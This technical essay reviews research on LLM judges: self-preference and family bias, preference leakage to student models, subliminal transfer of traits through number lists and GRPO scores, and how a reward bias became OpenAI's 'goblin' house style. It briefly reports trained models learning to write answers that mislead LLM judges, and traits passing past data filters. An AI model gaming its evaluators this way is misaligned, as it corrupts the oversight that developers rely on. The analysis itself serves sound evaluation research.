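On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time on average, only 0.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' about 42.7%, a difference of 19.3 points. GPT-4 favoured its own inferior news summaries 17.8 points less than other models' inferior summaries. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured exceeded the control, although about half of the individual tests found a statistically significant effect.

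Self-preference is therefore weaker than early studies suggested, but some models have it. The control is also imperfect because it matches answers only by whether they failed, and a judge's own failed answer could be less bad than another model's.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour models trained on its own output or that of a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a common arrangement in which one language model writes training examples for a smaller "student", and the same model or a related one then judges the student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, not previously tuned to follow instructions, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

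Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$ when the students of $i$ and $j$ compete, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

In one contest, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged, an average of 45.95%. The win rate under GPT-4o is 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above that average. Gemini's student won 63.2% when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o judged, an average of 54.05%. The win rate under Gemini is 16.9% above that average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

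Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth model. Averaged over two benchmarks, the scores were as follows:

| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
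| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage was large for some pairs and absent for others. We can't tell from the score alone which judge is responsible. When there are no ties, GPT-4o's extra 18.3 points for its own student and Gemini's extra 18.3 points for its own reflect the same disagreement, which a single biased judge could produce. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare answers to 100 questions. Relative to those people's judgments, Gemini favoured its students most, then GPT-4o, and Llama least.

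The effect weakened when the judges were less closely related to the models that trained the students. In the contest between the Mistral-based students of GPT-4o and Gemini, replacing the judges with the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the average score from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%. The score was also only 5.2% when students learned from the large models' comparisons through DPO instead of imitating their text. DPO is closer to the training on evaluator feedback that the claim describes.

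When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers, the judges did no better than chance. The answers did carry recognisable traces of their source, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, neither change lowered the score by more than about 4 points.

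All the judges in the main experiments date from 2024, several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about today's judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text and found that models built on Qwen tended to favour one another. LLaVA-1.5 also tended to favour its successors, which inherited much of its training pipeline. These results support the idea that related models share preferences, but the paper did not repeat Li and colleagues' experiment with student models.

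### Whether related models are simply better

A judge might favour related models because their answers are better. The leakage score partly addresses this by having two judges assess the same pair of students. If GPT-4o's student is better, Gemini should also prefer it, so a difference in quality alone should not produce a positive score. This assumes that the judges are equally competent. Suppose one student gives the better answer 60% of the time. An accurate judge related to that student picks it 60% of the time, while a less accurate judge related to its rival picks it 52% of the time. The score is positive even though neither judge is biased towards its own student.

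Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, offer a more thorough test. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers. The average support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$ can be written as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how well family $c$ does with all the judges, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from family $j$ in particular. This $\gamma$ is the taste term from the earlier formula for scores, averaged over one family's answers.

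An obvious way to measure bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. But with four families that comparison equals $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, so it mixes bias with quality. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate fixed and compare the judges, which leaves only $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$. The two methods give very different results:

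| Family | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Corrected bias | Uncorrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The uncorrected method makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi fair, mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. After correction, the two have the same bias, and judges from all four families favour their own family's answers, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. On average, a judge gave its own family's answers 55.1% support, equivalent to about 0.2 of extra reward under the Bradley-Terry formula. This effect is smaller than the 0.5 in the favoured-phrase example, but it is consistent.

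This design rules out a general difference in quality, but a judge might still be better at recognizing real merits in its relatives' answers. Awuni and colleagues tested this by adding blind human judgements on 248 pairs to their statistical model. The effect of family barely changed, rising from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. But the two human judges agreed only moderately with each other, so the test could have missed smaller differences in quality.

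The researchers also found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families, which may explain the bias. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the family effect by 61%. The researchers do not claim that familiarity causes the bias, since something else could make text both more predictable and more highly rated. Still, the result fits with Christian and colleagues' finding that a reward model gives higher scores to words to which its base model assigns high probability.

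The 6.7 points may understate the bias. Swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, which Awuni and colleagues counted as ties. Among the remaining pairs, the lift was 21.1 points, but those pairs are not a representative sample. They tested only older open-weight models, from four families, and did not include tasks with checkable answers, such as code.

### Debiasing and mixed panels

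Telling a judge to be impartial seems to do little. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already labelled. They measured bias as how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the answer it was expected to favour, minus how often it wrongly rejected that answer. The bias was 17.8 with no remedy and 18.3 when the prompt warned against self-preference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6, and paraphrasing the answers raised it to 18.7. The only large reduction, to 7.3, came from estimating the judge's bias on similar comparisons set aside for the purpose and then correcting for it. Roytburg and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and often increased self-preference in Qwen models.

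Another approach is to train the bias out. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on examples that varied the answers' order, length, format or source model but kept their meaning. The judge learned to give the same verdict despite these changes. Its agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% before training to 76.8% after, but it reached 75.7% without the debiasing stage. Agreement with human labels is also an indirect measure of bias, because it can improve without the judge becoming less partial to any model family.

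Developers can also use a panel of different judges. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges is $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth only 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, far more often than chance would allow. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5.

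These figures are a problem for anyone who relies on a panel for accuracy, but errors that judges share do not make their preferences idiosyncratic. A panel can still reduce the influence of preferences its judges do not share. If one judge in four gives a phrase 0.5 extra reward and the others are indifferent to it, the panel's average adds only 0.125, which real differences in quality can more easily outweigh.

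The choice of judges still affects the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, and the outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of judge model and prompt to check product data. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The panel did better than any of its members, but adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from the same family shared more errors on one dataset, but that family did not simply explain which errors judges shared. A developer that fills its panel with its own models may therefore keep many of the preferences those models share.

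## How an evaluator's preferences pass to the model it trains

The claim's second premise is that training passes an evaluator's tastes on to the model. Otherwise, differences in taste between developers' evaluators would not make their models differ. The formula for the optimal policy implies that training should pass on a preference when the policy can act on it, because outputs that the evaluator favours become more likely. But the formula covers only the kind of output that the evaluator scores, so it leaves open whether a model graded on one task also picks up its evaluator's preferences about unrelated things.

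A model can learn from an evaluator in three ways. It can imitate text the evaluator wrote, learn from the evaluator's choices between answers other models wrote, or write its own answers and receive a single numerical score for each. GRPO with a judge uses only scores, so the third method matters most for the claim, although it gives the model the least information about the evaluator.

### Imitation and subliminal learning

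A model that imitates another's text will pick up some of its habits. In the preference leakage experiments, a small classifier could usually identify which large model had produced a student model's training text. Imitation can also transmit preferences that never appear in the text.

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that does not mention the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences came to favour the same animal, even though the researchers had filtered the data.

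A preference can pass from teacher to student through numbers because a model uses the same parameters to produce numbers and animal names. Instructing the teacher to love cats slightly changes how likely it is to produce particular numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers shifts its parameters, which can also change its answers about animals. Earlier work found that the effect depended on the teacher and student being closely related, for example by starting from the same parameters.

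In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used their own multiple-choice questions to test Cloud and colleagues' student models. The students preferred the teacher's animal more than a control model did, by 6.52 for cats, 4.64 for pandas and 1.40 for lions, apparently in percentage points.

### Learning from labels

Magistrali and colleagues then tested whether a judge could pass on the same kind of preference without writing any of the training data. They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student, which had no instructions about animals, received prompts such as a request to continue the sequence 796, 689, 494. It wrote five continuations for each prompt, and the researchers discarded any that broke the rules.

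The judge calculated how probable each continuation was under two sets of instructions. One set told it that it loved cats, for example, and the other told it only to be a helpful assistant. The score was the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\Delta s = \log p(\text{numbers} \mid \text{cat instructions}) - \log p(\text{numbers} \mid \text{neutral instructions})$$

The researchers used the highest-scoring continuation as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. They trained the student on these pairs with DPO and, in a separate experiment, trained it to imitate the preferred answers.

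The experiment had two controls. For one, a judge with only neutral instructions chose the pairs. For the other, the researchers swapped the biased judge's labels, so that the student learned to prefer the answers the judge had rejected. If the labels carry a preference for cats, swapping them should make the student like cats less than the neutral control does. The changes under DPO, relative to that control, were as follows:

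| Judge's animal | Original labels | Swapped labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

The effect went in the predicted direction for all three animals, although it was small for pandas. Reversing the labels reversed the change, which a general side effect of training on numbers could not explain. Imitating only the preferred answers gave smaller gaps, between 1.22 and 2.26. A second round of training widened the gap for all three animals when the student imitated preferred answers, but narrowed it for all three under DPO.

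The published error ranges understate the uncertainty. They match the variation expected from 50 test questions and do not include differences between repeated training runs. Magistrali and colleagues also describe each comparison as carrying a single bit of information, but the judge chose the best and worst of five continuations, which allows 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits.

The scoring method is also unusual, because subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything except the preference for the animal, whereas a developer's judge would normally give one overall verdict. When the researchers had the judge choose between two continuations instead, the effect mostly disappeared or reversed. The student trained on the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels in 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for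 pandas. Successful transfer would have put these figures above 50%. Using a judge that had already been trained to love the animal raised the figures for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

### Learning from scores alone

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied the third route with standard GRPO. Their students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. Each student wrote its lists in groups of eight, and a judge gave each list one score. The lists could not include the relevant animals' names. Training lasted 80 steps and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

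The judge had the same base model as the student. Kim and Choi gave the judge a favourite animal, either by instructing it or by fine-tuning it on 400 examples. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list, with no neutral score subtracted.

GRPO changes a student in many ways that have nothing to do with the judge's favourite animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started from the same parameters and saw the same prompts, but one had a judge that loved sloths, for example, and the other a judge that loved lemurs. The researchers measured each student's preference as

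$$B = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{sloth}) - \log p(\text{lemur})\big]$$

over 40 sentences that left the animal's name to fill in. Transfer was half the difference between the changes in the two students:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big]$$

In one Llama experiment with number lists, $B$ fell by an average of 0.5945 in the first eight students with a sloth-loving judge and by 0.7718 in their partners. This gives $S = 0.0887$, in the expected direction. But both groups moved towards lemurs, and the judge's love of sloths only made that movement smaller. A positive $S$ therefore does not mean that a student likes the judge's animal more than it did before training.

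The experiment had 48 combinations of two student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two combinations because too few of the student's initial lists followed the rules. They established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 while holding the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, and an eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold. In all 18, the student's preference shifted toward the judge's, and six of the 18 used number lists.

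The experiment did not detect transfer in the other 28 cells, though it may still have been present. However, the cells are not fully independent because they share students and test sentences. Only ten cells passed a stricter correction that allows for any kind of dependence, even at a 10% false discovery rate.

### The four stages

To explain why transfer occurred in some cells and not in others, Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail separately.

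The first is emission: the judge's preference must show in its scores. The researchers compared judges with different favourite animals to judges with the same one. In 45 of the 46 cells, changing the favourite animal changed the scores more than changing the wording or the fine-tuning run did. Judges scoring invented words favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name. When judges scored numbers, the animal's name shifted them towards larger or smaller values.

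Much of this signal came from the animal's name and did not depend on the judge's attitude. A judge told that it hated an animal largely kept its preference for certain number sizes. When both judges' instructions named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked and which it disliked, the signal fell to a fifth or less of its former strength. Some judges fine-tuned in a similarly balanced way showed a clear preference when asked to compare the animals, but did not pass it on through their scores on unrelated text.

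The second stage is absorption, where the strings that the judge favours must also be strings that move the student's preference. For each string, let $d$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores. Let $k$ measure how much making that string more likely also raises the student's preference for sloths over lemurs. For $N$ strings and learning rate $\eta$, the expected transfer after the first step is approximately

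$$S_1 \approx \eta\,N\,\text{corr}(d,k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k$$

where $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$ are the standard deviations of $d$ and $k$. If the two are uncorrelated, the judges' disagreement has no systematic effect on the student's preference, however large it is. If the correlation is negative, the student initially moves away from the judge's animal. Averaged over several versions of each judge, this correlation itself correlated with the final transfer at 0.49 across 35 cells, so it helps to predict the outcome but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

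In the third stage, transfer, the small pushes must add up over 80 steps. They may not, because as the student changes, so do the strings it writes and the effect of each string on its preferences. In some runs, the correlation between $d$ and $k$ reversed during training.

The last stage is behaviour, and the change in probabilities often did not affect the student's actual answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells and found some movement towards the judge's animal in two, but neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the sloth and lemur cell described above, the student's measured preference moved without changing its choices, because a direct answer usually begins with a capitalised singular name and the probability of that form had not changed.

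The typical shift was small. With an $S$ of 0.035, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the paired students by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 7%. If one student chose the two names equally often, the other would choose the judge's animal about 51.7% of the time.

### Removing the difference between judges

To test the cause of the transfer, the researchers had both judges score every list during training and split the reward into two parts:

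$$r = c + \alpha s$$

Here $c$ is the average of the two judges' scores, and $s$ is half the difference between them (the score from the student's own judge minus the score from the other judge). Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary reward. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes only the difference between the judges' scores, so both students receive the same reward.

The researchers ran this test in two cells, with eight pairs of students in each. At $\alpha = 0$, transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The students still moved about as far from their starting point as before, so the intervention had not simply stopped them from learning.

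This is good evidence that the difference between the judges caused the gap between the students. The −0.034 gap is probably chance, since identical rewards should give an average gap of zero by design. But it is about as large as many of the effects in the main experiment, which shows how noisy eight pairs can be. The established results all come from at least 16 pairs. Doubling the difference between the judges ($\alpha = 2$) did not reliably increase transfer.

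Kim and Choi also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, again with students that wrote only word or number lists. After 80 steps, they established transfer in six of twelve conditions, but in two of those six the student moved against the judge's preference. Students' implied choices moved toward the judge's preference by at most one percentage point. Even a developer that planted a preference in its judge could not be sure which way a student would move.

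### What this means for idiosyncrasy

In these experiments, between 96% and 99.6% of the judges' effect was common to judges with different favourite animals. That common part pushed paired students in the same direction, so only the remaining 0.4% to 4% could give one student preferences that the other did not share.

But the judges in each pair were built on the same base model, so the common part of their scores may include preferences that another developer's judge would not have. Christian and colleagues found such differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. The common part of Kim and Choi's scores also correlated almost perfectly (0.98 to 1.00) with the student's own probabilities. Rewarding a student this way makes its most likely outputs even more likely. A developer that uses a copy of a model to score it could therefore strengthen habits that are common within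 that model's family and unusual outside it. The experiment does not measure this effect, because pairing the students cancels it out.

When Kim and Choi replaced the judge with one built on the other student's base model, they detected no transfer in any of the 46 cells. These judges still showed their preferences in their scores, but favoured different strings from the student's own judges. For the same lists, the difference between their two animals' scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the difference for the student's own judges. The direct comparison used only eight pairs per cell, so it could have missed weak effects, but when the researchers pooled all the cells, transfer from the student's own model was clearly stronger.

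This result suggests that hidden preferences pass only between closely related models. Such preferences would tend to stay within one developer's systems, and an outside judge used by many developers would not spread them to all of those developers' models. But the models had to be very closely related. The researchers also tested judges with eight billion parameters, including some from the student's own family, and detected no transfer in any of 16 tests. A developer that grades a small model with a much larger relative might therefore pass on few preferences in this way.

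These limits apply to hidden preferences, which reach the student through text on other subjects. A judge that rewards metaphors can teach any student that sometimes writes them to write more, whichever base model the judge uses. There are also reasons to doubt that hidden transfer is large in ordinary training. Kim and Choi's study used log-probabilities as scores, whereas a developer's judge usually writes a verdict or checks a list of criteria. Magistrali and colleagues got weak results with a judge that stated its choices.

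### Changing only the judge

The most direct way to test whether ordinary tastes pass on is to train copies of one model on the same task with different judges. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, a study of training with rubrics, did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They kept the starting model, the prompts, the rubrics and the training settings the same, and used three judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then evaluated all the results on difficult general prompts, creative writing and a Chinese test of legal reasoning:

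| Judge in training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Training with each of the three judges produced models of similar quality. Sonnet 4.6 was both one of the training judges and the evaluator, but it did not score the model trained with its own feedback higher than the others.

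Models that score equally well on a benchmark can still have different preferences. In the earlier example with three invented judges, one model could learn to write plainly and another to use metaphors, yet a benchmark that averages over the judges would give both the same score. Models with equal scores could also differ in ways that the benchmark's criteria do not cover, or a model could lose points for one habit and gain them back for another.

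*QUBRIC* does contain one sign of a difference in taste. The Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, so more of its student's outputs reached the maximum length. The scores in the table don't reflect this, except perhaps through points lost when an answer was cut off.

The rubrics were also designed to leave the judge little discretion. A typical criterion might require an answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, so the judge only has to check for that explanation. Even so, each judge tended to err in one direction. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. Such differences would probably have more influence if the criteria were about engaging or elegant writing.

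Other experiments that changed the judge also measured mainly quality. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the same model by DPO on labels from either GPT-4o or their own judge. The model's score rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o's labels and to 7.60 with their judge's. GPT-4o did the scoring, so here too the evaluator did not give the higher score to the model trained on its own labels.

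In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used judge models to train two small Qwen models, one older and one newer, on medical and scientific questions. When the judges wrote a critique and then marked each criterion as met or not met, replacing a small Qwen judge with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b raised the older model's average scores on four tests by 0.012 to 0.032, where 1 is a perfect score, but changed the newer model's scores by no more than 0.008. When the judges instead rated each criterion from 0 to 10, the same change raised the older model's scores by 0.002 to 0.030 and the newer model's by 0.011 to 0.034. A larger gpt-oss model did the final grading, which may have favoured models trained with the gpt-oss judge.

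In the same study, changing how a judge worked could affect scores as much as replacing it. When the small Qwen judge gave its verdict before its written critique rather than after it, the older model's score rose by 0.043 on one science test and 0.044 on the other. Two developers could therefore use the same judge and still train their models on different feedback.

Judges that seem similar can lead to very different behaviour in the models they train. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned several Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of one reference model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others gave a score immediately. After fine-tuning, the two kinds agreed with the reference model to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of answers.

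When Liu and colleagues used these judges for reinforcement learning, models trained with the immediate scorers received higher and higher scores from their own judges, but the reference model eventually rated them lower. Models trained with the reasoning judges also earned high ratings from the reference model, partly by learning to write answers that misled language models acting as judges. The choice of judge can therefore greatly change what a model learns, even when the judges seem alike in testing. However, the models were exploiting different weaknesses in judges trained towards the same standard, rather than learning the distinct tastes of different developers' evaluators.

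The preference leakage experiments come closer to testing whether an evaluator's preferences pass to the model, because the judges still slightly favoured student models trained on the judges' comparisons instead of on text the judges had written.

A stronger test would take judges from several developers and train several copies of one model with each judge, changing the random seed each time. Researchers could then measure the trained models' wording, their choices and the scores they give to other models' work. If models trained with the same judge resembled one another more than they resembled models trained with other judges, the judges' preferences would be the likely cause. The judge-swap experiments above report mostly benchmark scores, which are not enough for this comparison.

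## How a small reward bias grows into a house style

The experiments that changed only the judge mostly covered a single period of training, but developers train a model in many stages and often use one model's outputs to train the next. The claim's third premise is that differences between models persist or grow through this process. If they do, an evaluator's slight preference could become part of a house style, the recurring features of wording, format or tone that distinguish one developer's models. The best-documented case so far involves goblins.

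### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to GPT-5.1, which the company launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

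A bigger increase came with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that the words were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The option added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, telling the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it:

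$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Part of this difference comes from the prompt, which asks for playful language. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with these words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage measures how many datasets showed the bias, not how large the bonus was.

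OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common during training in samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

The company thinks reusing outputs as training data then made the habit stronger. Reward makes the tic more common, some outputs containing it become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model that imitates those examples produces the tic more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

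OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the habit when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

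### What OpenAI's evidence establishes

OpenAI investigated its own models, and outsiders can check only parts of its account. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction against mentioning creatures appears in a document OpenAI posted publicly. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentioning them unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* collected posts by users who had noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning such creatures, including one whose model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. These reports confirm that the habit existed but contain little about its cause.

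The evidence that the reward favoured creature words is fairly direct. It did so in 76.2% of datasets, though OpenAI did not publish how many there were. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more out of 21 would do so about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out from others, so a chance result is more likely than that figure suggests.

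The evidence for the feedback loop is more inferential, because OpenAI reports no training run that changed only the reward or only the reused data, so its figures cannot separate the two effects. OpenAI also does not specify what kind of evaluator produced the reward. The evaluator may have favored creatures in general, or it may have applied a request for playful writing too strongly. The case is therefore better evidence that a reward's bias can grow and spread than that different developers' evaluators start with different preferences.

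Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, provide an independent test of the spread in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked a model to mention a goblin in every answer, kept the answers that did, and fine-tuned models to imitate them under a fixed system prompt. They then counted goblins in answers to new questions, both with that prompt and with others. In one experiment, some models first went through a round of goblin training with no system prompt. The averages over three persona prompts were as follows:

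| Goblin training | Same persona prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training alone barely changed the model's answers under other prompts. This was also true when the persona prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, where the gap in goblin rate between that prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points. After general goblin training, though, the same persona training raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

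Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training changes behaviour widely when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to that default. They estimated closeness from the model's internal activity before training. Across 120 fine-tuned models covering four behaviours, the changes tended to spread less widely when that state was further from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

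This makes OpenAI's feedback loop more plausible, because fine-tuning on reused outputs could have made the goblin habit part of the model's default behaviour. But Zhao and colleagues tested the habit with supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning in a much larger model may spread a habit without reusing outputs. During training, OpenAI saw the habit become more frequent both with and without the Nerdy prompt.

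### Growth over repeated rounds

The formula for one round of training also predicts what happens over several. Suppose outputs containing a phrase earn extra reward $b$ and otherwise score the same as outputs without it. One round multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{\beta b}$. If the next round starts from the resulting model and measures its penalty from there, the odds multiply by the same factor again. Writing $p_n$ for the phrase's frequency after $n$ rounds,

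$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + n\beta b$$

The log-odds rise by the same amount each time. For a phrase that starts at 1%, with $\beta b = 1$, the frequencies are:

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 16.9% | 35.5% | 60.0% |

Under these assumptions, $n$ rounds at $\beta$ produce exactly the same model as one round at $n\beta$, so three rounds are equivalent to one round with a third of the penalty. If a developer resets the reference model each round, there is no fixed limit on how far its models can move from the original. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, the best policy would use the phrase 2.7% of the time, however many rounds followed.

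If two developers' evaluators give the phrase bonuses $b_A$ and $b_B$, their models' log-odds of using it differ by $n\beta(b_A - b_B)$ after $n$ rounds. If B's evaluator gives no bonus, A's model uses the phrase in 16.9% of outputs after three rounds, while B's model still uses it in 1%. If both evaluators give the same positive bonus, the two models remain identical and both approach 100%. In this calculation, repetition only magnifies existing differences between evaluators.

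OpenAI's findings are loosely consistent with this. A 175% increase in a rare word's frequency multiplies its odds by about 2.75, which adds about 1 to its log-odds. The proportional increases were also similar with and without the Nerdy prompt, as we would expect if training added about the same amount to the word's log-odds in both conditions. But OpenAI did not publish the word's frequency in each successive model, so we cannot tell whether the log-odds rose steadily.

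### What changes the rate of growth

The calculation assumes that the evaluator gives the same bonus in every round. If the bonus halves each round, the phrase never exceeds about 6.9% of outputs. If the bonus grows by half each round, the phrase reaches 54% after three rounds. A penalty of the same size as the bonus cancels one round of growth. When developers often replace their evaluators with ones that have unrelated preferences, habits drift in no steady direction.

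A small reward bias could grow in self-rewarding training, where the model being trained also acts as the judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced this method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Over successive rounds, their model's answers earned better ratings and also became longer. Training changes both how the model writes and how it judges, so a habit that affects both could reinforce itself.

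The formula does not fit every case of repeated training. For example, the hidden preferences that Magistrali and colleagues studied weakened in a second round of DPO.

Filtering slows growth when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. Suppose the next model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its fine-tuning data, and a filter removes a share $f$ of the outputs containing the phrase. The filter multiplies the phrase's odds by $1-f$. Since each round of reward multiplies them by $e$, the filter stops the growth when $(1-f)e = 1$, or $f \approx 63\%$. A developer can easily catch that share of the outputs that mention goblins by searching for the word, but would have much more trouble catching the same share of outputs with a slightly overconfident tone.

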